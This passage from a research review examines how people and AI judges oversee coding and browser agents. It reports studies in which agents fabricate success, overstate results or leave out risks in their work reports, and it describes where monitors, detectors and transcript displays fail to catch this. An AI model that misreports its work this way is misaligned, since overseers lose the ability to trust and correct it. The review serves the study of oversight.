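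*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes similar behaviour in coding agents that have made a decisive error. They usually keep working after they have lost any chance of success. When they can't recover, they commonly fabricate a success instead of reporting the failure.

### False claims in everyday work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 435 reports from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, which come from ordinary use. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. One researcher made the judgements and another verified them, which is a weaker check than having two people judge the reports independently.

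The rate for individual claims is lower. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about one in five of 2,356 claims was unfaithful. The discredited estimate from the same collection of sessions was 35.3%, but it counted every claim that no action supported as unfaithful, whereas Yang and colleagues set aside claims that the records couldn't settle.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, researchers studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing much of the work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request that the user cared about hadn't changed.

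The user discovered this because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case, an agent said it had fixed a database problem, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. Both users noticed the effects of the problem without needing the transcript. But someone with the HTTP 500 risk in her code would see nothing wrong until a customer with two devices changed a password.

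Developers probably leave most false claims unchallenged. Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions and used developers' objections to identify inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 of these reports. If that list is complete, there were about six objections per 100 sessions, whereas 37 of every 100 reports contained an unfaithful claim. This comparison is rough because the samples and definitions differ, and because a developer may notice a false claim and fix the problem without objecting.

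Challenging a claim also takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

One detector, a language model given instructions based on the known types of false claim, compared each agent's report with the transcript. It caught 87.0% of the false claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 59.7% when given a one-line request. An interface could use such a detector to mark doubtful claims in a report. But the detector checks only what the agent wrote, so it can't catch a risk that the agent leaves out entirely.

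### Do people notice what is missing?

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems draft patient messages and consultation notes for doctors to approve. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had physicians review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians missed most of the errors, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors.

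Reviewers may be more likely to miss an omission from an agent's report when it concerns something they didn't expect the report to cover. A doctor has a fair idea of what a message about a patient's treatment should include. A programmer likewise expects to hear about tests and may notice if the agent doesn't mention them, but she has no such expectation about a risk that the agent discovered while working.

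By contrast, AI judges in a study by Fox and colleagues were worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. The researchers made flawed copies of correct clinical notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They gave a language model the notes and the consultation transcript, and measured how often it scored the flawed copy below the correct one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

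In practice, a judge has no correct copy to compare against. Of the four versions that scored notes from 0 to 10, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct notes, which is hardly better than chance. A model from another developer did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the correct ones, but it was still much better at spotting added or altered facts than omissions.

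Fox and colleagues think asking a model whether a note is missing anything fails because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. They had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2%. Neither version worked well when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else.

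The physicians' results are in a similar range, but the two groups did different tasks on different material. Fox and colleagues had no human reviewers of their own and call the comparison only indicative. They also cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document alongside. Seeing the source might help people notice gaps, but only an experiment that showed it to some reviewers and not others could establish this.

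The number of omissions a reviewer counts also depends on what the reviewer thinks a document should contain. In published audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the share at 23.1% in *One note in three*, their audit of three commercial products. They then gave an AI reviewer the same suspected errors with a strict instruction and with a lenient one. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

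Measurements of agents' reports are open to the same problem. The omission rate of 0.906 was calculated as if every file an agent opened were worth reporting, and the 4,799 questions cover facts that a model selected as important. The unread files are the clearest case of an omission, because the user had asked the agent to review them. A team measuring omissions in its own agents' reports could decide in advance what every report must include, such as which tests ran and which files the agent skipped, and count only the missing items.

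## User studies of displays for agent transcripts

A reviewer who suspects that an agent's report has left something out can open the transcript, but must then find the relevant step among hundreds. Several research groups have built displays to help, usually by summarising the steps, rearranging them or linking them to the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether a display helps people catch an agent's mistakes. It reports three studies with 12 participants each.

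All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Its standard display lists the plan, each action and a short summary of each group of actions, beside screenshots of the pages the agent visited. The final answer comes at the end of the list. The participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

### What people missed in the standard display

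The team first watched people use the standard display. Each participant ran three tasks at once, because people often leave an agent running while they do something else. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times a year.

Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, as it did in six runs. Three of the participants in those runs didn't notice, and the three who did still didn't get the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

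The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers were wrong, as was one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its running text that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

These figures measure how often a person and an agent failed together, so they aren't miss rates for reviewers. The agent made most of the mistakes, and nobody used a different display for comparison. The closest result to a detection rate comes from a very small sample, in which three of six people overlooked the guessed price.

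When checking the agent's work, four participants concentrated on the final result rather than the steps, and four others looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. A price the agent guessed looks like any other number in a final answer, so it gives people who focus on the result no reason to open the transcript.

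### Three shorter displays

Participants had complained that the standard display was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries:

- The flowchart had a box for each main action and arrows showing their order.
- The citation design was a short text explaining the answer and how the agent reached it, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

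Clicking on part of a summary opened the screenshots that supported it, with the relevant area highlighted. The full transcript stayed available at the side of the screen. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether the answers in finished runs were correct. They could also reply that they had too little information to tell, which counted as correct for some tasks.

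| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by only six verdicts. Each design also had its own three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier.

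Participants spent longer with the specification and went back to the full transcript more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Part of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the extra time and from the transcript itself. One participant found the specification so confusing that "I mainly had to go check the whole trajectory myself". A hard-to-follow display might even help people catch errors if it leads them to check the evidence.

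Another problem with the citation design was that its text didn't always follow the order of events. One participant pointed out that an error early in a run casts doubt on everything after it, which is hard to see when the display reverses the steps. The same problem would affect any interface that starts with the agent's conclusion and works backwards.

Participants liked the specification best and the standard display least. But some also ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, and in that ranking the standard display came first because of its detail. They seem to have disliked reading all the steps but believed they needed them.

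### A combined display

For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the transcript. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled the transcript to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the standard one. Two answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

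The table gives the effect of the combined display as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard | Combined | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
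| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors caught | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Of these intervals, only the one for confidence in wrong answers that people accepted excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The abstract reports that the new display reduced the time people spent finding errors, but the interval for time includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no reduction.

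The confidence result also calls for caution. The study reports nine intervals. If the display had no effect and the nine measures were independent, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The result is also based on only 11 verdicts per display, some of them probably from the same people. It is a warning worth testing in a larger study.

The small rise in accuracy, from 35 correct verdicts out of 48 to 37, came entirely from participants accepting more right answers. According to the published averages, they accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the standard display and all 24 with the combined display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display.

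Reviewers' confidence may have been less useful for spotting wrongly accepted answers with the combined display. With the standard display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the right ones (5.05), so a team could send low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the combined display, the figures were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so confidence would not help a team choose which approvals to recheck.

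Letting participants use the web freely may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Many did the task themselves and compared answers, which works equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Why sensible steps and green ticks reassured people

Participants in the comparison of summaries who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows which steps the agent took but little about how well it carried them out. An agent can visit the right website and open the right page but copy the wrong price. In the billing example, a flowchart would show the agent fixing the fault, running the tests and writing its report, the same steps a careful programmer would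 take.

Participants caught some errors by paying attention to the process. One noticed that the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether the author of a review had a child. An outline of the process shows when a step is missing but usually not when one was done badly.

Highlighted evidence had a similar effect. Some participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every condition they could think of. When several screenshots supported one point, some participants didn't look at all of them. They saw that evidence existed and trusted its content.

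The green ticks could also mislead readers, because the researchers assigned them based on the agent's own account. If the transcript wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a tick, which a reader could easily take for the result of an independent check. "It just seems like it's 100% confident," one participant said. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that false ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

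If the marks came from the action log instead, the billing example's claim that all tests passed would get a red cross. Many requirements are harder to verify automatically, and a real system would make mistakes that the researchers' handmade labels did not contain.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. In the last study, nine of the twelve verified things like arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, while people missed errors in other parts of the process. One participant said they could confirm individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Listing the agent's assumptions and what it looked for but didn't find partly addresses this problem. Participants praised both features, and one suggested putting the most important assumptions first.

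The combined display was meant to avoid the trade-off between detail and length by using the summary as an index to the transcript. This partly worked, in that all 12 participants consulted the transcript's text at some point, compared with half of those who used the separate summaries. They still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers, so many of them had trouble finding or recognising the error after they had opened the transcript.

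The wrong answers came from browser agents running GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. Each task was a question with one correct answer. Reviewers of a long software project would have much more to read and could not redo the work in five minutes.

### Four displays that rearrange the transcript

Four other systems from 2026 highlight different parts of the record. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) visually separates an agent's reasoning, requests and results, and adds a timeline. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a run as a chain of icons, with failed actions in red, and links each icon to the full record. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) summarizes each step in one sentence and shows the code changes made up to that point. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a long research run into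 a tree, with the user's goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | New display against old | Was finding errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Existing dashboard | 93% against 80% of questions correct | Not separately |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Coding agent's own log | 95% against 76% of questions correct | Mixed with other questions |
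| Hutter and Pradel | 12 | Raw log files | Bug found in 6 of 10 against 2 of 12 attempts | Yes, in the agent's program |
| Suh and colleagues | 14 | Chat and file viewer | Higher ratings, lower workload | No |

The results for AgentGUI look much better than those for the combined display, but its participants had easier tasks. They answered questions about what an agent had done, how long it had taken and what files it had produced, and the quiz included directions to the relevant kind of information. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. This shows that AgentGUI helps people look things up faster, which is useful to a reviewer who already has a question. Part of the difference in accuracy between AgentGUI and the dashboard comes from one participant, who scored only 50% with the dashboard.

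Participants in the VibeTrace study answered ten multiple-choice questions about real coding sessions, five with each display. Some questions asked them to locate an error or explain its cause, while others only tested whether they had understood the run. Response times fell from 100 seconds to 44 with VibeTrace, but Yan and colleagues don't report results for the error questions separately. Participants who were asked where an error was also learned that there was one, which reviewers of ordinary work aren't told.

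The red marks are useful when an action openly fails. One VibeTrace user, whose agent had not produced the web page he asked for, found three red steps. The first was a temporary limit on web searches that did no lasting harm. The other two led him to the cause, the agent's lack of a tool for writing files. The marks don't reveal a wrong assumption or a false claim of success, because neither makes an action fail. The "no tests found" message in the billing example would turn red only if the test program had reported it as an error.

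Participants in the AgentStepper study knew that each run contained a bug, but they had to find it themselves. The bugs were in the program that connects the language model to its tools, and each had made the agent fail. In one run, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. One person in six worked this out with the raw logs, compared with three in five with AgentStepper, where the record of code changes showed that nothing had changed. The tool's false report resembles a false claim in an agent's report, so the result suggests that placing independent evidence next to a claim helps people see the contradiction.

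Hutter and Pradel call the improvement in finding bugs statistically significant, but the samples are small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.07 for the pooled results (6 of 10 against 2 of 12), and even that figure assumes that two attempts by the same person are independent. AgentStepper made little difference to how well people understood a run overall, with median scores of 67% and 64%.

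Atlas is the most relevant of the four to placement, because both displays gave access to the same transcript, including the directions that the agent had rejected. The standard display scattered these directions through a long sequential account. Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions much higher with Atlas (a median of 6.0 against 3.8), and some felt that the standard display had hidden the rejected directions altogether. One participant said that Atlas gave "much of the same information" but was easier to take in.

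The participants who gave those ratings could see which display was new, and each reviewed a different run with each display. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish whether Atlas makes verification more accurate. People can feel better informed and still miss the same errors, as may have happened with the combined display.

In a later trial, six participants used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This failure did not appear in the summary. Most of the six stayed in the chat and didn't discover the alternative views of their results on their own, so a better view may do little for reviewers unless it opens first.

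### How developers decide what to check

Outside the laboratory, reviewers seldom have a prepared question or a known bug to look for. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. When asked how they reviewed agents' code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, 53% concentrated on understanding the agent's approach, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

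Flowcharts also show an agent's approach, and people who judged wrong answers from flowcharts accepted most of them. Understanding the approach is useful to developers, but they still need to check how the agent carried it out.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly spot-checked an agent's work. Some had begun to write detailed specifications with the agent before it started, assuming it would follow them. The researchers and engineers interviewed for Atlas described how this can go wrong. One confirmed that an agent had followed the plan and later discovered an error in the code that affected the result. Another found by accident that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Both agents had done roughly what they were asked, and the mistakes were in details that a plan doesn't contain.

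Selective reading is normal even among experienced users. Thirteen of the 14 people who tested Atlas said they usually skimmed an agent's outputs and picked out what looked important, while two said they read from beginning to end. Text that looks important is therefore, in effect, marked for the reader, and when the agent writes the headings and summaries, it strongly influences what stands out.

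People may also check less as the work goes on. Catalan and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers working with a coding assistant. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the engineers' engagement declined over the course of a task and they overlooked details of what the assistant produced. This is consistent with fading attention, but four people are too few to show that people are more likely to miss late errors.

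The same paper summarises a comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of several strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. A strategy might therefore reduce the number of problems users encounter without making them better at correcting those that remain.

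### No direct test of placement

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing placement in *Looks Fine to Me*. In their experiment, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent's code was correct. In the second, it contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks that run before new code joins a project. In the third, the defect made those checks fail, so the participant saw a failure on the screen.

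Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Eye tracking and activity records helped show how this happened. Some participants ran only generic checks, some never produced any evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had such evidence in front of them but misread it. Highlighting could help people who overlook evidence, but not when the evidence doesn't exist yet.

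The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because participants who were given a failed check had evidence that those with a silent defect had to produce themselves by running a suitable test. An experiment could isolate placement by showing the same failed check at the top of the screen to some participants and 140 steps down to others.

Interviews the group conducted beforehand suggest that such a difference could matter. Several of the 12 interviewees, all regular users of AI, said that only a visible failure had made them realise they weren't paying attention, so a failure buried in the transcript would not have interrupted them. One said a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Others had stopped checking after a series of successes.

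None of these studies compared how often people caught the same problem when it appeared at the top of the screen, in the agent's report or deep in the transcript. The combined display changed the summary, marks, links and layout all at once. Atlas kept the underlying record the same but collected ratings instead of counting errors. The evidence that placement affects detection still comes mainly from code review.

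The effect of placement on how people weigh errors is even less clear. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct and how sure they were, but not how serious they thought an error was. One participant in the first study noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". A red cross beside the word "all" in the list of requirements might have changed that person's mind.

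## Experiments with content moderators' screens

Content moderators decide whether posts, comments and videos break the law or a platform's rules. Researchers have shown people the same posts in different interfaces and compared their verdicts, usually with more participants than in the user studies of transcript displays. Most posts fit on the screen and take seconds to read, so the results are better evidence of how people judge a problem than of how they find one.

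### What the screen contains

Reddit is made up of discussion communities moderated by volunteers. Doubtful posts and comments go into a moderation queue when users report them or an automatic filter holds them back. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes three versions of the queue's screen. The oldest lists each item's text, its author and the number of reports. On the newer website, clicking an item opens a panel with the reasons for the reports and part of the surrounding conversation, and clicking the author's name opens another with that person's history in the community. The mobile app has neither panel.

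Other screens also show the rule or a machine's verdict. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested a screen with the reported post, the text of the rule it supposedly broke, and two buttons for the verdict. Facebook's German form for reporting illegal content lists 22 legal provisions, nearly all in the order of the criminal code, with "Something else" at the bottom. The person reporting a post has to know which provision applies.

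### How a queue orders the cases

Moderators can sort Reddit's newer queue by age or number of reports, or pick items in any order. Of the 106 moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey who used the queue, 56 worked through it in sequence at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items to catch arguments still in progress, while others started with the oldest because that seemed fairer. The survey did not measure decisions, so it can't show whether moderators review the fiftieth item less carefully than the first.

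A shared order also causes duplicate work. In *Modeling the Modqueue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) simulated a team clearing 100 reports, without observing real moderators. Each simulated moderator saw the same list and took the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The researchers based these percentages on studies of how people read search results. A team of ten took 208 time steps on average, when 50 would have been enough without duplication, and each moderator opened about 60 reports to finish 10. Giving each moderator a different random order cut the time by 54% on average across team sizes.

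The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since nobody in it ever looks past the second report. But about three quarters of the moderators in the later survey had worked on an item at the same time as a colleague, though most said this was rare.

Random orders might also help a team that reviews AI outputs. If reviewers get tired towards the end of a list, a fixed order gives the same cases the least attention every time. Shuffling would stop the lapses from always falling on files or transcripts with names late in the alphabet, though it wouldn't make reviewers less tired. Urgent cases would also no longer come first.

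### When the context is somewhere else

Over 84% of the surveyed moderators left the queue at least sometimes to look for more context, and users of the newer screen, which has extra panels, did so too. Most often they wanted to read the rest of the conversation, to judge a comment's tone or see whether a quarrel was getting worse. Others looked up the author's past behaviour or earlier decisions by fellow moderators. One moderator of a book community searched the web to check whether a cover was real.

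Moderators sometimes found more problems when they left the queue. One moderator always opened the full thread after finding a comment that broke a rule. The context wouldn't change the verdict on that comment, but other people in the conversation had often broken the rule too. A moderator who stayed in the queue would have judged the comment correctly but missed the other violations.

Moderators disagree about how much context is relevant. One checked whether the author of a borderline joke had a history of trolling anywhere on Reddit, while another refused to consider behaviour outside the community. A designer who puts the author's whole history on the screen therefore takes a position on what should count in the decision.

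The survey can't show how many mistakes moderators make when they don't look further. Experiments seldom show it either, because researchers tend to choose posts that make sense on their own.

### A recommendation, or the case for and against

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why they think it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI help with such reports. Their 450 participants were ordinary internet users in Germany, not professional moderators, and could earn a bonus for correct answers.

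Each participant looked through 12 invented posts, ten harmless and two illegal. The illegal posts were two versions of the same offence, such as selling prescription drugs or calling for an arson attack. To report a post, participants chose a legal category, gave reasons and said what the platform should do about it.

One group of 150 had no AI help. A second group saw one category already highlighted as the recommendation, with a short reason for it. The third group saw arguments for and against the candidate categories, with none highlighted. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this approach evaluative AI.

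In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The wrong category was the same on both screens, and on the for-and-against screen it had stronger supporting arguments than its rivals. There were three kinds of error:

- A near miss was a closely related offence, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred.
- An overbroad error was a related category that covered too much.
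- An out-of-scope error was a category with no bearing on the post, such as data forgery for a hateful comment.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of participants with the for-and-against screen (111 of 150) chose the right category, compared with 46% of those with the recommendation (69 of 150). These totals give an odds ratio of about 3.3. The study reports an odds ratio of 10.96 (95% interval 4.35 to 27.65), but this applies only to near misses, the reference category in the statistical model.

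Readers can also roughly reconstruct the results for each kind of error from the published odds ratios and group sizes, if they ignore differences between the legal cases.

| AI error | Correct with recommendation | Correct with for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |

On these estimates, the for-and-against screen greatly helped people reject plausible errors but made no difference for absurd ones, which most people rejected anyway. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the screen helped with all three kinds of error, but their coefficients imply an odds ratio of roughly 0.8 for out-of-scope errors.

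When the AI was right, 82.0% chose correctly with the for-and-against screen and 86.7% with the recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant, but a separate test did not show that the screens were equally good. The median time was 236 seconds with the for-and-against screen and 204 with the recommendation. The evidence for this delay is borderline, with a p-value of 0.0498 in one test and 0.064 in another.

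If AI errors are rare, a small loss when the AI is right could outweigh a large gain when it is wrong. Assuming both measured differences are accurate, the for-and-against screen produces more correct choices overall only if 28 × w is greater than 4.7 × (1 − w), where w is the share of cases in which the AI errs. This requires an error rate above about 14%. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the illegal posts. With a more accurate AI, it might make sense to reserve the slower for-and-against screen for cases where the AI is unsure, as Sekwenz and colleagues suggest.

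Choosing the right category did not make people's responses milder. After an overbroad error, 92% of participants with the for-and-against screen wanted a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81% of those with the recommendation, a difference that was not significant. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because it excluded people who had reported harmless posts.

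Arrangement alone may not explain the 28-point gain, because the screens also differed in content. Both offered the same categories, but one highlighted an answer in advance and the other added arguments, including some for the right answer. The gain may have come from removing the highlight, from the extra text, or from people thinking for longer. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same arguments and highlight an answer for only half the participants.

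### Marking words in a post

Calabrese and colleagues had earlier tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, most of them hateful, in three blocks of 800. One block had no explanations, one had generic explanations that gave the text of the rule, and one had structured explanations that marked words in the post and labelled their role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be labelled as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

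Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, or roughly four hours of work, that comes to about 18 minutes. Generic explanations saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind, even on posts where the researchers had supplied a wrong explanation.

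The order of the blocks complicates these results. Of the nine moderators who started with structured explanations, three were significantly slower with them and two were faster. Of the 16 who reached them later, seven were faster and none were slower. The posts differed from what many moderators usually reviewed, so they may have needed time to adjust regardless of the screen design. Each block came first for eight or nine people, which should roughly cancel out the effect of practice on the average, but an individual moderator who sped up in a later block may just have become used to the posts.

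The study is now partly of historical interest. The best published model at the time had an F1 score of only about 53% at producing structured explanations, so the researchers used explanations from human annotators and deliberately added errors. Explanations from a current AI system would contain different errors, perhaps more persuasive ones. Also, 90% of the posts the moderators checked did break the rules, so agreeing with the screen was usually right.

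### Hiding or softening offensive text

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered the posts themselves to try to protect moderators from distress. Their 80 participants, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, rated the severity of 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, and decided whether to delete each one.

The control group saw the original text with important words marked. A second group saw the same text with the target of the comment hidden under a grey bar. A third saw softer wording in place of the offensive expressions, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall". The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

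| Screen | Correct verdicts | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Severity (1 to 5) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 3.94 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 3.56 | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 3.66 | 26.1 |
| Both, original on click | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 3.58 | 25.2 |

Park and colleagues don't report the share of harmless comments deleted, but it can be calculated from the other figures. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments deleted and the share of harmless comments kept. The control group was 79% accurate and deleted 62% of the hateful comments, so it must have kept 2 × 79 − 62 = 96% of the harmless ones and deleted 4%.

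Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 20 people in each, this is weak evidence of no effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the hidden-target group and the control group runs from a 12-point loss to a 4-point gain. Groups with similar accuracy can also behave differently. The group that could reveal the original deleted more of both the hateful and the harmless comments, and the effects on accuracy cancelled out. One participant in the softened-wording group said she often imagined the worst when deciding what to delete.

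The clearest effect was on severity ratings, which all three altered screens lowered significantly compared with the original text, by 0.28 to 0.38 points. However, people did not delete significantly fewer comments. Similarly, the going-concern auditors' estimates changed much more than their reports did.

The last group's lower ratings could be due to the milder wording they saw first, rather than to having the evidence behind a click. The ratings also don't separate comments that participants revealed from those they left covered. Half of those interviewed from this group said they revealed the originals often because they felt responsible for making an accurate decision. Another participant checked the original wording only when a sentence read oddly, and one revealed it only twice in the session to avoid the stress.

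When they went over their decisions in the interview, some people without a reveal button wanted to delete comments they had kept, often ones in which the grey bar or the softer wording had hidden a slur. In those cases, they had understood the sentence well enough but couldn't see the word that counted against it.

### Marking moments in a video

Long videos are more like transcripts, because a reviewer has to decide where to look. *VideoModerator* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a screen for checking recorded shopping broadcasts. Coloured segments on the timeline marked periods that a model had flagged as risky, and other panels summarised the pictures and speech. Twelve volunteers judged 72% of videos correctly with this screen and 62% with a plainer one, and took 32.5 seconds per video instead of 39.6. The videos averaged 8.6 minutes, so with either screen the volunteers judged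 them without watching most of the footage.

One video broke the rules only at the very end, and participants with the plainer screen skimmed it and missed the violation. The model wrongly marked another video that was harmless, and people spent longer deciding whether to believe the marks. Each of these observations comes from a single video, and the new screen had summaries as well as marks, so the marks alone may not explain the results. Before this experiment, 80 professional moderators had used a version with only the coloured timeline for a week. They missed 81% fewer violations than past records would suggest, but nobody used the old screen that week for comparison.

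### From posts to transcripts

A highlighted answer probably also sways people who review transcripts, at least when they give a verdict. An AI monitor's "minor issue" label on a run is much the same kind of recommendation as the highlighted legal category. Reviewers may accept a label that is plausible but wrong, which researchers call overreliance. A screen could instead show evidence for and against each claim in the agent's report, much as a requirement list does for each part of the task.

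For the billing agent's claim that all tests passed, the report would be the evidence in favour and the "no tests found" message at step 140 would be the evidence against. But a person or a monitor would first have to find that message, whereas in the reporting experiment the right category was always on the list, however weak the arguments for it. If a monitor overlooks the message, the column against the claim will be empty, which could reassure reviewers more than a screen without that column.

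Missing context is likely to be a bigger problem with transcripts than with posts. A search tool might show a reviewer only step 140 and a few steps around it, leaving out any later test run that supports the agent's claim. Reddit moderators are used to opening the full conversation, but the developers who mostly skimmed their agents' logs might not open the full transcript, so an excerpt should at least link to later steps that could change its meaning.

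A summary of an agent's work could also use softened wording, such as "adjusted the test configuration" for switching off a failing test. The HateBuffer results suggest that reviewers would judge the softened version less serious than a plain description, although the effect may not carry over, because offensive language provokes emotions that a configuration file doesn't. A link to the original command would help only the reviewers who open it.

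The time savings from marked words are the least likely to transfer to reviewing AI transcripts. Snapchat's moderators could see the whole post whether or not the marks were right, whereas marks in a transcript also influence which steps a reviewer opens. The video experiment is a better guide to transcript review, but it was small.

Serious problems may also be much rarer in transcripts than violations were in most of these experiments, which would make false alarms matter more. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contained a serious problem, reviewers who performed as the HateBuffer participants did with the original text would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 40 good transcripts. With softened text and a reveal button, they would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 130.

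## Position effects in the human labels that train reward models

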